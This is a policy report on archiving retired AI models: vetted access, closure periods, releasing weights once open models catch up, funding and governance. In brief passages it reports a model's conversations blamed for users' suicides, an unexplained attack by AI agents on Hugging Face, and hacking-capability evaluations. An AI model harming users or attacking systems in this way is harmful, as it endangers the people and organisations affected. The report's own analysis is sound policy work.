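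The schedule below is hypothetical. It allows 53 days for review, the American agencies' average in 2025 for an application to one agency.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | She submits her questions, explains why she needs activations and lists the results she wants to take away. |
| 2 to 53 | Two outside experts review the project while staff check her identity and train her in the rules. |
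| 54 to 67 | She tests her program at home on the small mock model. |
| 68 | The custodians rebuild the encryption key. Staff load the model and confirm that it reproduces the recorded test. |
| 68 to 69 | She runs the experiment and analyses the results in the secure room. |
| 70 to 79 | Two members of staff check what she wants to take away. |
| 80 | The archive releases the approved results and keeps her prompts, settings and full set of answers. |

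The experiment produces 20,000 answers of about 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. Generating them would take just under three hours if the machines together produced 1,000 tokens a second. With 32 chips at $3 an hour each, the computing would cost less than $300. Reviewing the application and checking the results take 62 of the 80 days.

Checking could take even longer if she wanted to leave with every answer. At a minute each, one person would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to read them all. She therefore asks for a table of average scores, 50 answers to quote, and 100 numbers showing how well her program guessed the user's party from each layer. Staff check the quotations for private addresses, long passages of song lyrics and dangerous instructions. They also rerun her program to confirm that the 100 numbers are what she says they are.

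Archive staff should not consider whether a researcher's conclusions embarrass the developer. If they withhold anything, they should give a reason, and the researcher should be able to appeal to someone outside the archive. Another researcher who doubts her findings can apply to examine the model's full set of answers without repeating the experiment.

### Does vetting keep out critics?

A system of approved researchers could easily favour professors at well-known universities. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) asks how such programmes can admit a diverse range of researchers without entrenching existing inequalities. Journalists and campaigners may find it especially hard to get access, because an archive that depends on developers for deposits may not want to upset those developers.

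The archive can reduce this danger by limiting what vetting covers. Reviewers should ask who the applicant is, whether she can follow the security rules and whether the project needs the access she has requested. They should not require a university post or a favourable view of the company. A fixed deadline and a right of appeal, both of which the American agencies already have, would make it harder to block an unwelcome request. The archive should also publish how many requests it refuses and why, so that outsiders can see if it turns away journalists more often than academics.

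People who fail or refuse vetting could still send in prompts for staff to run and receive the answers after the usual checks, much as NDIF runs experiments on its own machines for remote users. This would be slower than a conversation with the model, but enough to test a claim about how it used to respond.

A public list of projects could also warn a company that a journalist is investigating it. The archive could keep a project off the list until the journalist publishes or a year passes, and withhold the application from the developer during that time. The reviewers would still know about the project, so some journalists will prefer to hide the important question in a large batch of ordinary ones.

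## When closed material opens: closure periods and declassification

Most archives restrict a confidential record only for a closure period, after which anyone can read and copy it. The equivalent for a closed model would be publishing the weights, which goes much further than letting vetted researchers use them in a secure room. British and American archives have decades of experience with rules for opening secret papers, and some of those rules work badly.

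### Terms of 20, 25 and 72 years

Britain's "20-year rule" is two rules, according to The National Archives' *20-year rule FAQs* (2012). One law makes government departments transfer historically valuable records to the archive, and another requires the release of most of them. Parliament shortened both periods from 30 years to 20 in 2010, and The National Archives' timetable gave departments from 2013 to 2022 to transfer 18 years' worth of records.

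Some departments fell behind. The foreign ministry now has until 2029 to review its high-priority files from 1996 to 2002, according to FCDO (2025). A file from 1996 will be 33 years old by then, so it may open later than under the old rule. The defence ministry (MOD) warns that it may keep finding overdue records because of its size and history.

Departments can also ask for longer closure. An advisory council chaired by a senior judge examines these requests, though it can't overrule a department. It considered 4,230 of them in the year to March 2026 and queried 966, according to The National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26*. In response, departments amended 315 requests and withdrew 63, together about 9 percent of all requests considered.

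The US census has a simpler rule. The government releases individual answers after 72 years, a period that two officials agreed on in 1952 and Congress wrote into law in 1978. The 1950 answers opened on 1 April 2022, and the 1960 ones are due in 2032. Nobody has to review each form, because the main risk is to the privacy of living people, and that risk fades at a fairly predictable rate.

Since the 1990s, the United States has had a 25-year limit on keeping most historically valuable security records classified. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) declassifies these records on 31 December of the 25th year after they were created, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Records from 2001 reach that date at the end of 2026. Agencies can exempt information on nine grounds, according to NARA's *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*, but a panel of senior officials from several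 agencies can reject or amend an exemption. At 50 years, the main remaining exemptions are for the identities of human intelligence sources and for "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

The White House's *21st Century Government* presented the order as establishing that no record may stay classified indefinitely. That principle does not cover nuclear weapons data. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it until officials decide that publishing it would be safe, and they have no deadline for deciding.

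### Refusals and backlogs

The 25-year limit is not fully automatic, because agencies try to review their records before the date arrives. In the 2016 financial year they reviewed 102 million pages, declassified 44 million and kept the other 57 percent closed, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017). Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) criticized the 2018 annual report for leaving out the total number of pages reviewed, which made it harder to tell whether the system was improving.

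People can also ask for particular documents before the limit. In 2015 agencies reviewed 391,103 pages on request and withheld about 10 percent entirely, according to infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016). The appeals panel has often found agencies too cautious. Between 1996 and 2019 it decided on 3,168 documents, opening 32 percent in full and 43 percent in part, according to ISCAP (2019). These rates may not hold for classified documents in general. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a small group of researchers dominates the appeals, and they presumably choose cases they have a good chance of winning.

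The panel's bigger problem is delay. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, when it received 60 appeals and decided 24. At that rate it would need more than 50 years to clear the backlog even if nobody filed another appeal. On 17 August 2026, the director of the office that supervises classification signed new procedures, which ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* calls long overdue. It is too early to know whether they have reduced the backlog.

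British panels reach very different results from the American panel. In the year to March 2026, they considered 680 requests for closed records, challenged the reasons for secrecy 68 times, and got six records opened in full and 13 in part, less than 3 percent of the total. Unlike the American panel, they see cases before the archive refuses them, including many that nobody would have appealed. Delay is a problem in Britain too. In 2024 the National Archives granted 11 percent of information requests in full and failed to respond to 70 percent, according to Democracy for Sale's *Government transparency hits new record low*. The government blamed a surge of requests for military service records.

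A model archive would have far fewer decisions to make, perhaps a dozen a year. But it could not use the American panel's most common compromise, which is to open part of a document, because nobody can redact a dangerous skill from a file of weights.

### Mistaken releases and machine-assisted review

In 1998 Congress told the Department of Energy to look for nuclear weapons data in files that other agencies had opened to the public by mistake. By 2006 its staff had checked more than 200 million pages and withdrawn 6,640, for roughly $22 million, but they could not recover photocopies that readers had already made. Such mistakes are more likely when files are released quickly. In March 2025 the US National Archives rushed to release files on the assassination of President Kennedy and exposed the Social Security numbers of more than 400 people.

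However, careful human review is becoming impossible because offices produce so many electronic records. The Cabinet Office, which supports Britain's prime minister, holds at least 12.9 billion pages of documents and emails, and the total grows by about 8 percent a year, according to *AI to review government records* (Canning and Jaillant, 2025). At a page a minute, the Cabinet Office would need more than 10,000 full-time readers just to keep up with the new pages. It uses AI to choose which records to keep or delete, an easier job than judging whether a record is safe to publish.

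American agencies are testing AI for declassification review. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a research laboratory's tests of AI on real records and a demonstration of the CIA's own tools. In an earlier pilot on old diplomatic cables, the State Department reported that its program agreed with human reviewers at least 97 percent of the time. At that rate, the program could disagree with reviewers on up to 3,000 of every 100,000 cables, and some of those could contain secrets that it would have released.

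An archive could use similar tools on the documents that come with a model, such as safety reports and system prompts. To judge the weights, it has to run the model and test what it can do.

### How quickly open models catch up

A model's weights become less dangerous to publish once anyone can download something equally capable. An archive could therefore tie the release of a model's weights to the progress of open-weight models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch's index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

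*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested them on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

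| Published | What the test measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The newest figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The tests differ, so these figures don't prove that the gap is growing. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so on its own tests the gap had narrowed. The general figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

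### Three designs, applied to three models

The archive could open every model after a fixed term, review a model when someone asks, or open a model a set time after an open-weight model has matched it. The table applies each design to three models, using illustrative periods.

| Model and launch date | Fixed term of ten years | Requests allowed after five years, with a year to decide | Two years after an open model matches it |
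|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | March 2033 | By March 2029, if approved | July 2026 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | August 2035 | By August 2031, if approved | April 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | February 2036 | By February 2032, if approved | June to September 2028 |

According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and the first to do so was Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024. The first open model to beat GPT-5's score of 150.0 on Epoch's index appears to be Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 151.6 and came out on 20 April 2026. That was eight months after GPT-5, twice Epoch's average gap for 2026, so an average is a poor guide to any one model. The dates for open models matching Claude Opus 4.6 are projections based on a gap of four to seven months.

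With a fixed closure period, everyone knows the opening date in advance and nobody can delay it by arguing. But a ten-year period would keep GPT-4 closed for more than eight years after Meta gave away a model of similar ability, and it might be too short for a model that could design a new disease.

Review on request can handle both cases if somebody asks and the reviewers keep up. The American appeals panel is a warning of what happens when reviewers fall behind. If they miss a deadline, an ordinary document can reasonably open by default, but a model should stay closed because nobody can take back its weights once they are released.

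The capability trigger is the only design in which release depends on how much danger it would add. With this trigger, GPT-4 would already be open, and historians could be studying the model on their own machines.

### Why the trigger can mislead

It is hard to establish that one model matches another. Epoch's margins of error put GPT-5's score between 146 and 158 and Kimi K2.6's between 148 and 159, so the two may be equal, or either could be several points better. The finding also depends on the test. GLM-5.2's result on AISI's short tasks would have started the two-year clock for Claude Opus 4.6 in June 2026, but its result on the simulated networks would not have.

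A more serious problem is that a general index is a poor measure of particular dangers. OpenAI filtered some material about chemical and biological weapons out of the training data for its 2025 open-weight models. An open model with such gaps could match an archived model's average score but lack its dangerous knowledge. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results. Even within hacking, Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 set a record for open models but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

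Some harms have little to do with a model's ability. Open models passed GPT-4o long ago, so a trigger that releases a model once open models surpass it would soon release GPT-4o. Yet bereaved families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they blame partly on conversations with that model. An archive could not use tests of mathematics or hacking to decide whether to publish a model that some users find hard to stop using.

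Old weights can also become more capable in use. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures the length of hacking task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, its score rose to 10.5 hours, with no change to the weights. Better tools and further training could have a similar effect years after a model is retired. The open model that matched the retired model would usually benefit too, which limits the extra danger, but the two might not improve equally.

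The trigger could also fail, because it relies on companies continuing to release strong open models. Alibaba, one of the main Chinese developers of open models, already keeps some of its best models closed, including Qwen3-Max.

When another model matches an archived one, the archive should start a review instead of releasing the weights automatically, because a mistaken release would be permanent. The reviewers would fine-tune both models, give them current tools and compare them separately on each serious danger. If the archived model was no stronger on any danger, the archive could publish it. Otherwise, it would repeat the comparison two years later. At a fixed date, perhaps 20 years after launch, the archive would have to explain publicly why any model was still closed. Models with weapons-related abilities, if anyone keeps them, should have no opening date, like nuclear weapons data.

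### What developers have released so far

OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 worked roughly like a closure period. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then others had built similar models, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

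Elon Musk's company xAI has gone furthest in publishing models that it has replaced. In March 2024 it released the weights of Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters. This was the model before it was trained to hold a conversation, so a historian can't use it to recreate the original chatbot. In August 2025 xAI released Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year, under a licence that forbids using it to train other large models. He said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, but it had apparently not been released when that period ended in February 2026.

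Almost all large American developers now support open weights in general. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed that weekend. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, this left Anthropic as the only major AI company that had not signed. The letter did not oblige signatories to publish old models, and by October OpenAI had still not answered the Austrian-led coalition's request for GPT-4o.

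Developers who keep their weights closed usually cite safety and competition. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, cited both in 2023 for disclosing so little about how GPT-4 worked. The safety argument is strong for a current model. AISI explains that a developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that others can strip out its safeguards. Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, replied that attackers change their methods much faster than a hospital can change its defences.

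GPT-4 is old and too weak to add much to an attack or a defence, so neither the safety argument nor the defensive one is a strong reason to keep it closed. Competition better explains why it remains closed. That reason should also weaken with time, but the company alone decides when to open the model. Musk made his promise to open Grok 3 in a social media post, and nobody could enforce it. A developer could instead put the conditions for opening a model in its deposit agreement, with a date for the first review.

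## Who would pay for a model archive and who would govern it

A deposit agreement that sets a review for 2046 is useful only if the archive still exists in 2046. Until then somebody has to pay for guards, engineers and lawyers, and whoever pays may want a say in what the archive keeps and who can use it.

### A sample budget

Suppose an archive holds 50 models, each the size of the trillion-parameter example, and accepts ten more a year. The table compares a vault that only stores them with an archive that also runs them for readers. Some figures come from published prices and accounts, and the rest are assumptions.

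| Annual cost | Vault | Archive that runs models |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Secure site | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Computing | $20,000 | $650,000 |
| Staff | $600,000 | $2,600,000 |
| Audits and security tests | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Legal reserve | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | $1,270,000 | $5,000,000 |

The 50 models total 100 terabytes, which fits on six LTO-9 tapes. Three copies take 18 tapes, which would cost $1,800 at an assumed $100 each. The rest of the storage budget covers tape drives, safes and replacements.

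The vault can rent space in buildings that somebody else already guards, but an archive with readers needs its own site. Keeping one guard on duty at all hours costs $438,000 a year (8,760 hours at an assumed $50 an hour). The other $362,000 is for rent and maintenance.

The example model fits on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median rent of $4.61 an hour per chip in November 2026, so 16 chips would cost about $646,000 a year. Prices ranged from $2.09 to $13.78, or about $293,000 to $1.9 million a year for all 16. These rents are only a guide, because an archive could not put closed weights on an ordinary cloud server. It would have to buy the machines or have a supplier install them at the secure site. The vault needs chips only to test new deposits, and a day's rent for 16 of them would be about $1,770.

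The budget assumes an average of $200,000 per employee, including benefits. For comparison, two senior engineers at the Internet Archive each earned about $220,000 in 2024, according to the tax return in Siviq's *Internet Archive*. The vault has three employees, and the archive has 13: four engineers, four security specialists, three archivists, a lawyer and a director.

The archive's $400,000 for audits would pay for five specialists to spend eight working weeks trying to break in, at $2,000 a day each. The legal reserve is harder to set. The Internet Archive spent $2.19 million on lawyers in 2024, about 9 percent of its expenses, and the model archive would need more than four years to save that much.

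Staff account for more than half of the archive's budget, and storage accounts for 1 percent. Adding a 51st model would require little more than a day of testing and some space on a tape. But this budget pays for only one model to be loaded at a time, so readers would have to book time. Keeping all 50 loaded would take 800 chips and cost $32 million a year, and computing would then cost more than everything else combined.

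### How large an endowment?

An endowment pays for an institution out of investment returns. If the archive costs C a year and the fund earns a real return r, meaning the return after inflation and fees, the fund must be at least

E = C / r

At a real return of 4 percent, $5 million a year needs $5 million / 0.04, or $125 million.

| Real return | Endowment for the vault | Endowment for the archive |
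|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $42 million | $167 million |
| 4 percent | $32 million | $125 million |
| 5 percent | $25 million | $100 million |

The formula assumes that costs rise no faster than inflation. If they rise faster by a rate g, the divisor becomes r − g. If pay and security costs rose one percentage point faster than inflation, the archive would need $167 million even at a 4 percent return. The archive would also have to cut its budget or spend its capital if the $125 million fund lost a fifth of its value in the first year, because 4 percent of the remainder would be only $4 million.

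Few libraries could raise $125 million, but it is only about 1 percent of the price that Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face.

### How other archives pay their bills

The Internet Archive depends mainly on gifts. In 2024 it received $18.3 million in contributions and earned $7.4 million from services. Gifts are unpredictable. ProPublica's *Internet Archive* shows that contributions fell from $23.1 million in 2022 to $16.1 million in 2023, when the organisation spent $9.0 million more than it received. At the end of 2024 its net assets were less than $1 million, enough for about two weeks of spending. These accounts leave out part of the operation, a sister organisation that had revenue of $16.0 million in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Internet Archive US*.

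CLOCKSS, a non-profit archive of scholarly journals and books, collects dues from publishers and libraries. It keeps its collection closed until no publisher offers the material any more, so it works much like the vault in the budget. Its annual revenue of $1.7 million is also close to the vault's estimated cost. When CLOCKSS published that figure, it had 491 publishers and 300 libraries as members and had opened 66 journals. Its *Business History* reports that publishers' fees covered 99 percent of its technical costs by 2016 and 2017.

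Portico, a similar service, held 560 terabytes when it passed 1,000 publishers and 1,000 libraries (Knowledgespeak's *Participation in Portico exceeds 1,000 publishers and 1,000 libraries globally*). That is as much data as 280 models of the example's size. Both services set their fees according to a member's size.

| Service | Who pays | Lowest annual fee | Highest annual fee |
|---|---|---|---|
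| CLOCKSS | Libraries | $520 | $17,295 |
| CLOCKSS | Publishers | $265 | $31,455 |
| Portico, journals only | Libraries | $1,000 | $25,462 |
| Portico, journals only | Publishers | $250 | $81,960 |

The CLOCKSS fees are for 2024 (libraries) and 2025 (publishers). The Portico fees come from Portico's *Getting started* and its page of the same name for publishers.

Membership dues can fall behind costs. APTrust (2026), a preservation service that American university libraries run together, announced its first new fee schedule in more than a decade after showing members how a reduction in hosting support would affect its finances. A model archive that uses a university's building or a company's donated chips should include the value of that help in its costs, because the host may withdraw it.

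Public grants pay for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service for open-weight models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $9 million for it. The grant runs from May 2024 to April 2028, which is about $2.3 million a year, and NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The service will need new funding when the grant ends. The grant pays for software and training as well as chips, but it doesn't have to cover guarding secret weights, because the service has none.

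National archives have steadier income because governments include them in the annual budget. Congress gave the US National Archives more than $400 million for running costs in 2024, so a $5 million model archive would add about 1 percent.

### Levy, fees, public money or endowment

A levy on developers is the fairest source of funding, since they profit from the models and create the need for an archive by withdrawing them. A publisher with revenue of just over $200 million pays CLOCKSS about 0.016 percent of it, which gives an idea of a tolerable rate. At that rate, a developer with revenue of $10 billion would pay about $1.6 million, and three such developers would nearly cover the archive's costs.

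Publishers pay CLOCKSS partly because libraries insist on archiving. According to CLOCKSS, most library agreements require publishers to archive what they sell. Governments, hospitals and universities could likewise refuse to buy access to a closed AI model unless its developer has agreed to deposit it. This would not need a new law, and a developer that wanted public contracts would find it hard to say no.

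The blogger Vale is more pessimistic in *AI Model History is Being Lost* (vale.rocks). Johnson and Obradovich suggested in 2024 that developers could run old models on request and charge users for the cost. Vale objects that this would limit access to this history to people with money, and that a company could still turn away a journalist who was investigating it. Johnson and Obradovich also suggested that a public body or other third party could host many developers' models and save money through scale. Vale doubts that there is, or will be, enough demand to make this financially viable. Vale prefers open release but concludes that companies have no real incentive for it.

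Vale is probably right that readers' fees could not support an archive. Running models adds $3.73 million a year to the cost of the vault. With 100 projects a year, each would have to pay about $37,000, and with ten, $373,000. There could easily be as few as ten, since Yale's emulation service fulfilled three requests in about five years. Fees could still help if companies that needed a retired model for a lawsuit paid the full price while academics and journalists paid nothing.

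But low demand is a much weaker argument against storing the models, because the vault is cheap and nobody can store a model later if its developer has deleted it. The vault and readers' access should therefore have separate funding. Developers could pay for the vault with a one-time contribution for each model they deposit. Contributions of $635,000 for each of the first 50 models would raise the $32 million that the vault needs at a 4 percent return. Public grants and larger customers could then pay for readers' access. If a grant ended, the archive would have to close its reading room for a time, but it would not lose the models.

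A single payment into an endowment is also safer for the archive than annual dues, because a developer that has already paid cannot threaten to stop. A publisher can leave CLOCKSS on 30 days' notice and stop paying, though CLOCKSS normally keeps the content (CLOCKSS (2024)).

### Five possible hosts

The ratings below are judgements about typical institutions, and a particular library or foundation could be much better or worse.

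| Host | Independence | Security competence | Legal powers | Lifespan | Trust abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National library | Good from developers, weaker from its government | Usually modest | Legal deposit, if parliament extends it to models | Very long | Moderate among allies, low among rivals |
| AI safety institute | Part of a government, and often needs developers' cooperation | High for testing models, less proven for storage | Usually few | Uncertain | Low among rivals |
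| Independent foundation | Good if no funder dominates | It has to hire or borrow it | Contracts only | As long as its money lasts | Fairly good in a small, neutral country |
| Intergovernmental body | Good from companies and any single state | It has to borrow it from members | Treaty protection for its premises and files | Long, but members can leave | Highest |
| Developers' consortium | Poor | High | Contracts only | As long as members find it useful | Low |

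A national library is the natural choice for keeping models permanently, but few national libraries have experience guarding something that a foreign intelligence service wants. The AI safety institutes know far more about dangerous models. But the British one has existed only since 2023, and in 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus. Such rapid change makes an institute a risky custodian for models that need to be kept for fifty years.

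A consortium would be the easiest host to set up, because its members already have secure computers and people who can run the models. But each member would have reason to refuse a historian whose findings might embarrass it, and to be lenient with the other members in the hope of the same treatment.

An intergovernmental body would have the strongest legal protection. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations makes the UN's archives inviolable wherever they are, and a treaty could give a model archive the same status. But negotiating the treaty would take years, and developers would retire many more models in that time. Member states can also leave, as the United States did when it withdrew from the WHO.

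That leaves an independent foundation as the most practical host for ordinary retired models. One such foundation, Internet Archive Switzerland, describes its planned Gen AI Archive as the world's first comprehensive archive of AI models. Its charter commits it to the "universal accessibility of all knowledge", which would suit open-weight models but could conflict with a decades-long embargo. The foundation might argue that delayed access is better than none, but a developer would want the delay written into the deposit agreement. It also has no public record of keeping secrets. A new foundation with a narrower charter might be safer for closed models, with a national library ready to inherit them. The few models that remain dangerous belong at a government site with stronger defences, even though foreign researchers would trust it less.

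### Funders, host governments and rivals

The CLOCKSS board has twelve libraries and twelve publishers. Opening part of the collection requires at least three-quarters of the members to vote in favour and no more than two to object. The libraries need the votes of at least six publishers to open anything, and any three members can block a release. This is reasonable for journals, because CLOCKSS usually opens them only after no publisher has offered them for six months, when few people have a reason to object. The developer of a retired model is usually still in business, and its competitors may not want to set a precedent by opening old weights. Developers should be able to give evidence to a model archive's board but not vote.

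A funder without a vote can still influence an archive that fears losing its funding. No funder should provide more than a fifth of the annual budget, and the archive should publicly disclose every gift. A large one-off gift to the endowment is less worrying if the donor cannot take it back or choose who manages it.

Governments can also pressure an archive by changing its leadership. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the Archivist of the United States, Colleen Shogan, who had held the job for less than two years. A foundation's director is harder for a government to remove, but the foundation's building is still under some government's jurisdiction.

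Because custodians in several countries hold the key shares, police who seized the encrypted tapes could not read them. But staff have to decrypt a model on the day a reader uses it, and a determined government could wait until then to seize it. A government has little reason to do this for a domestic model, since it can pressure the developer directly. The danger is greater for foreign models, so an archive should not run a sensitive model in a country that the developer's government distrusts.

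Rivalry between the United States and China makes a single world archive of closed models unlikely. Neither government would want its companies' weights in the other's territory, and each would suspect that the other could get into a neutral vault. Each could instead keep its own companies' models in its own vault, with both vaults under the same rules. The governments would exchange catalogues and hashes, and each could send inspectors to watch the other's staff recalculate the hashes. The inspectors could then confirm that a file was still there without being able to run it.

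This arrangement would leave each government free to destroy or use the models in its own vault, much as the United States and Russia each control one of the smallpox stocks. It would still be better than archiving no closed Chinese models. In the meantime, a neutral foundation could archive the many important Chinese models that are open-weight.

### Minimum rules

Any host would need rules at least as strict as these before it accepted a closed model.

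| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who sits on the access board? | Three researchers who use archives, two archivists, two security specialists, a privacy lawyer and a representative of the public. No more than three come from one country. None has worked for a developer or owned its shares in the past three years. |
| How does the board decide? | Five of the nine can approve supervised use. Seven must agree to publish weights. |
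| Who can order deletion? | A court with authority over the archive, or a separate safety panel of five people with no stake in research on the model. |
| Who can act in an emergency? | The head of security can seal a model for up to 30 days but cannot delete it. |
| Who hears appeals? | A retired judge, an archivist and a security specialist, chosen by a national academy that gives the archive no money. They must decide within 60 days. |
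| Who inherits the holdings? | A named institution in another country, which already has an encrypted copy and a licence to keep it. |

Requiring seven votes out of nine keeps both parts of the CLOCKSS rule, since seven is more than three-quarters of nine and leaves at most two objections. CLOCKSS also takes down opened content if its publisher asks. A model archive should not copy this takedown rule, because a developer could use it to hide an embarrassing model.

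The safety panel would need four votes to delete a model. If the deposit agreement set a deletion date, as it might for a dangerous model, the panel would instead need four votes to postpone it. To delete the archive's copies, at least three of the five custodians would destroy their key shares in front of witnesses. No single country's courts could force a deletion. That protects the collection from a hostile government, but a victim of a model trained on abusive images might have to go to court in several countries. The safety panel should therefore be able to hear requests from victims too.

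Applicants could appeal against a refusal of supervised use, and the appeal panel could overrule the board. The panel could only ask the board to vote again on publishing weights, which is irreversible. If the appeal panel missed its 60-day deadline, the applicant would get black-box access to any model that the safety panel had not classed as dangerous. This would give the archive a reason not to let appeals pile up as they have in Washington.

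CLOCKSS's agreement lets publishers withdraw their content if the organisation closes. If CLOCKSS fails to repair a serious breach, such as a security failure, within 30 days of notice, publishers can also demand proof that it has destroyed its copies. For closed models, either rule could return the only surviving copy to the developer, which might then delete it. After a closure or an unrepaired breach, the tapes should instead go to the successor, and the key custodians should take instructions from the successor's board. The archive should keep at least one year of the vault's costs, $1.27 million, in a separate account to pay for the move. It should also rehearse the handover with an open-weight model, so that nobody has to work out the procedure during a bankruptcy.
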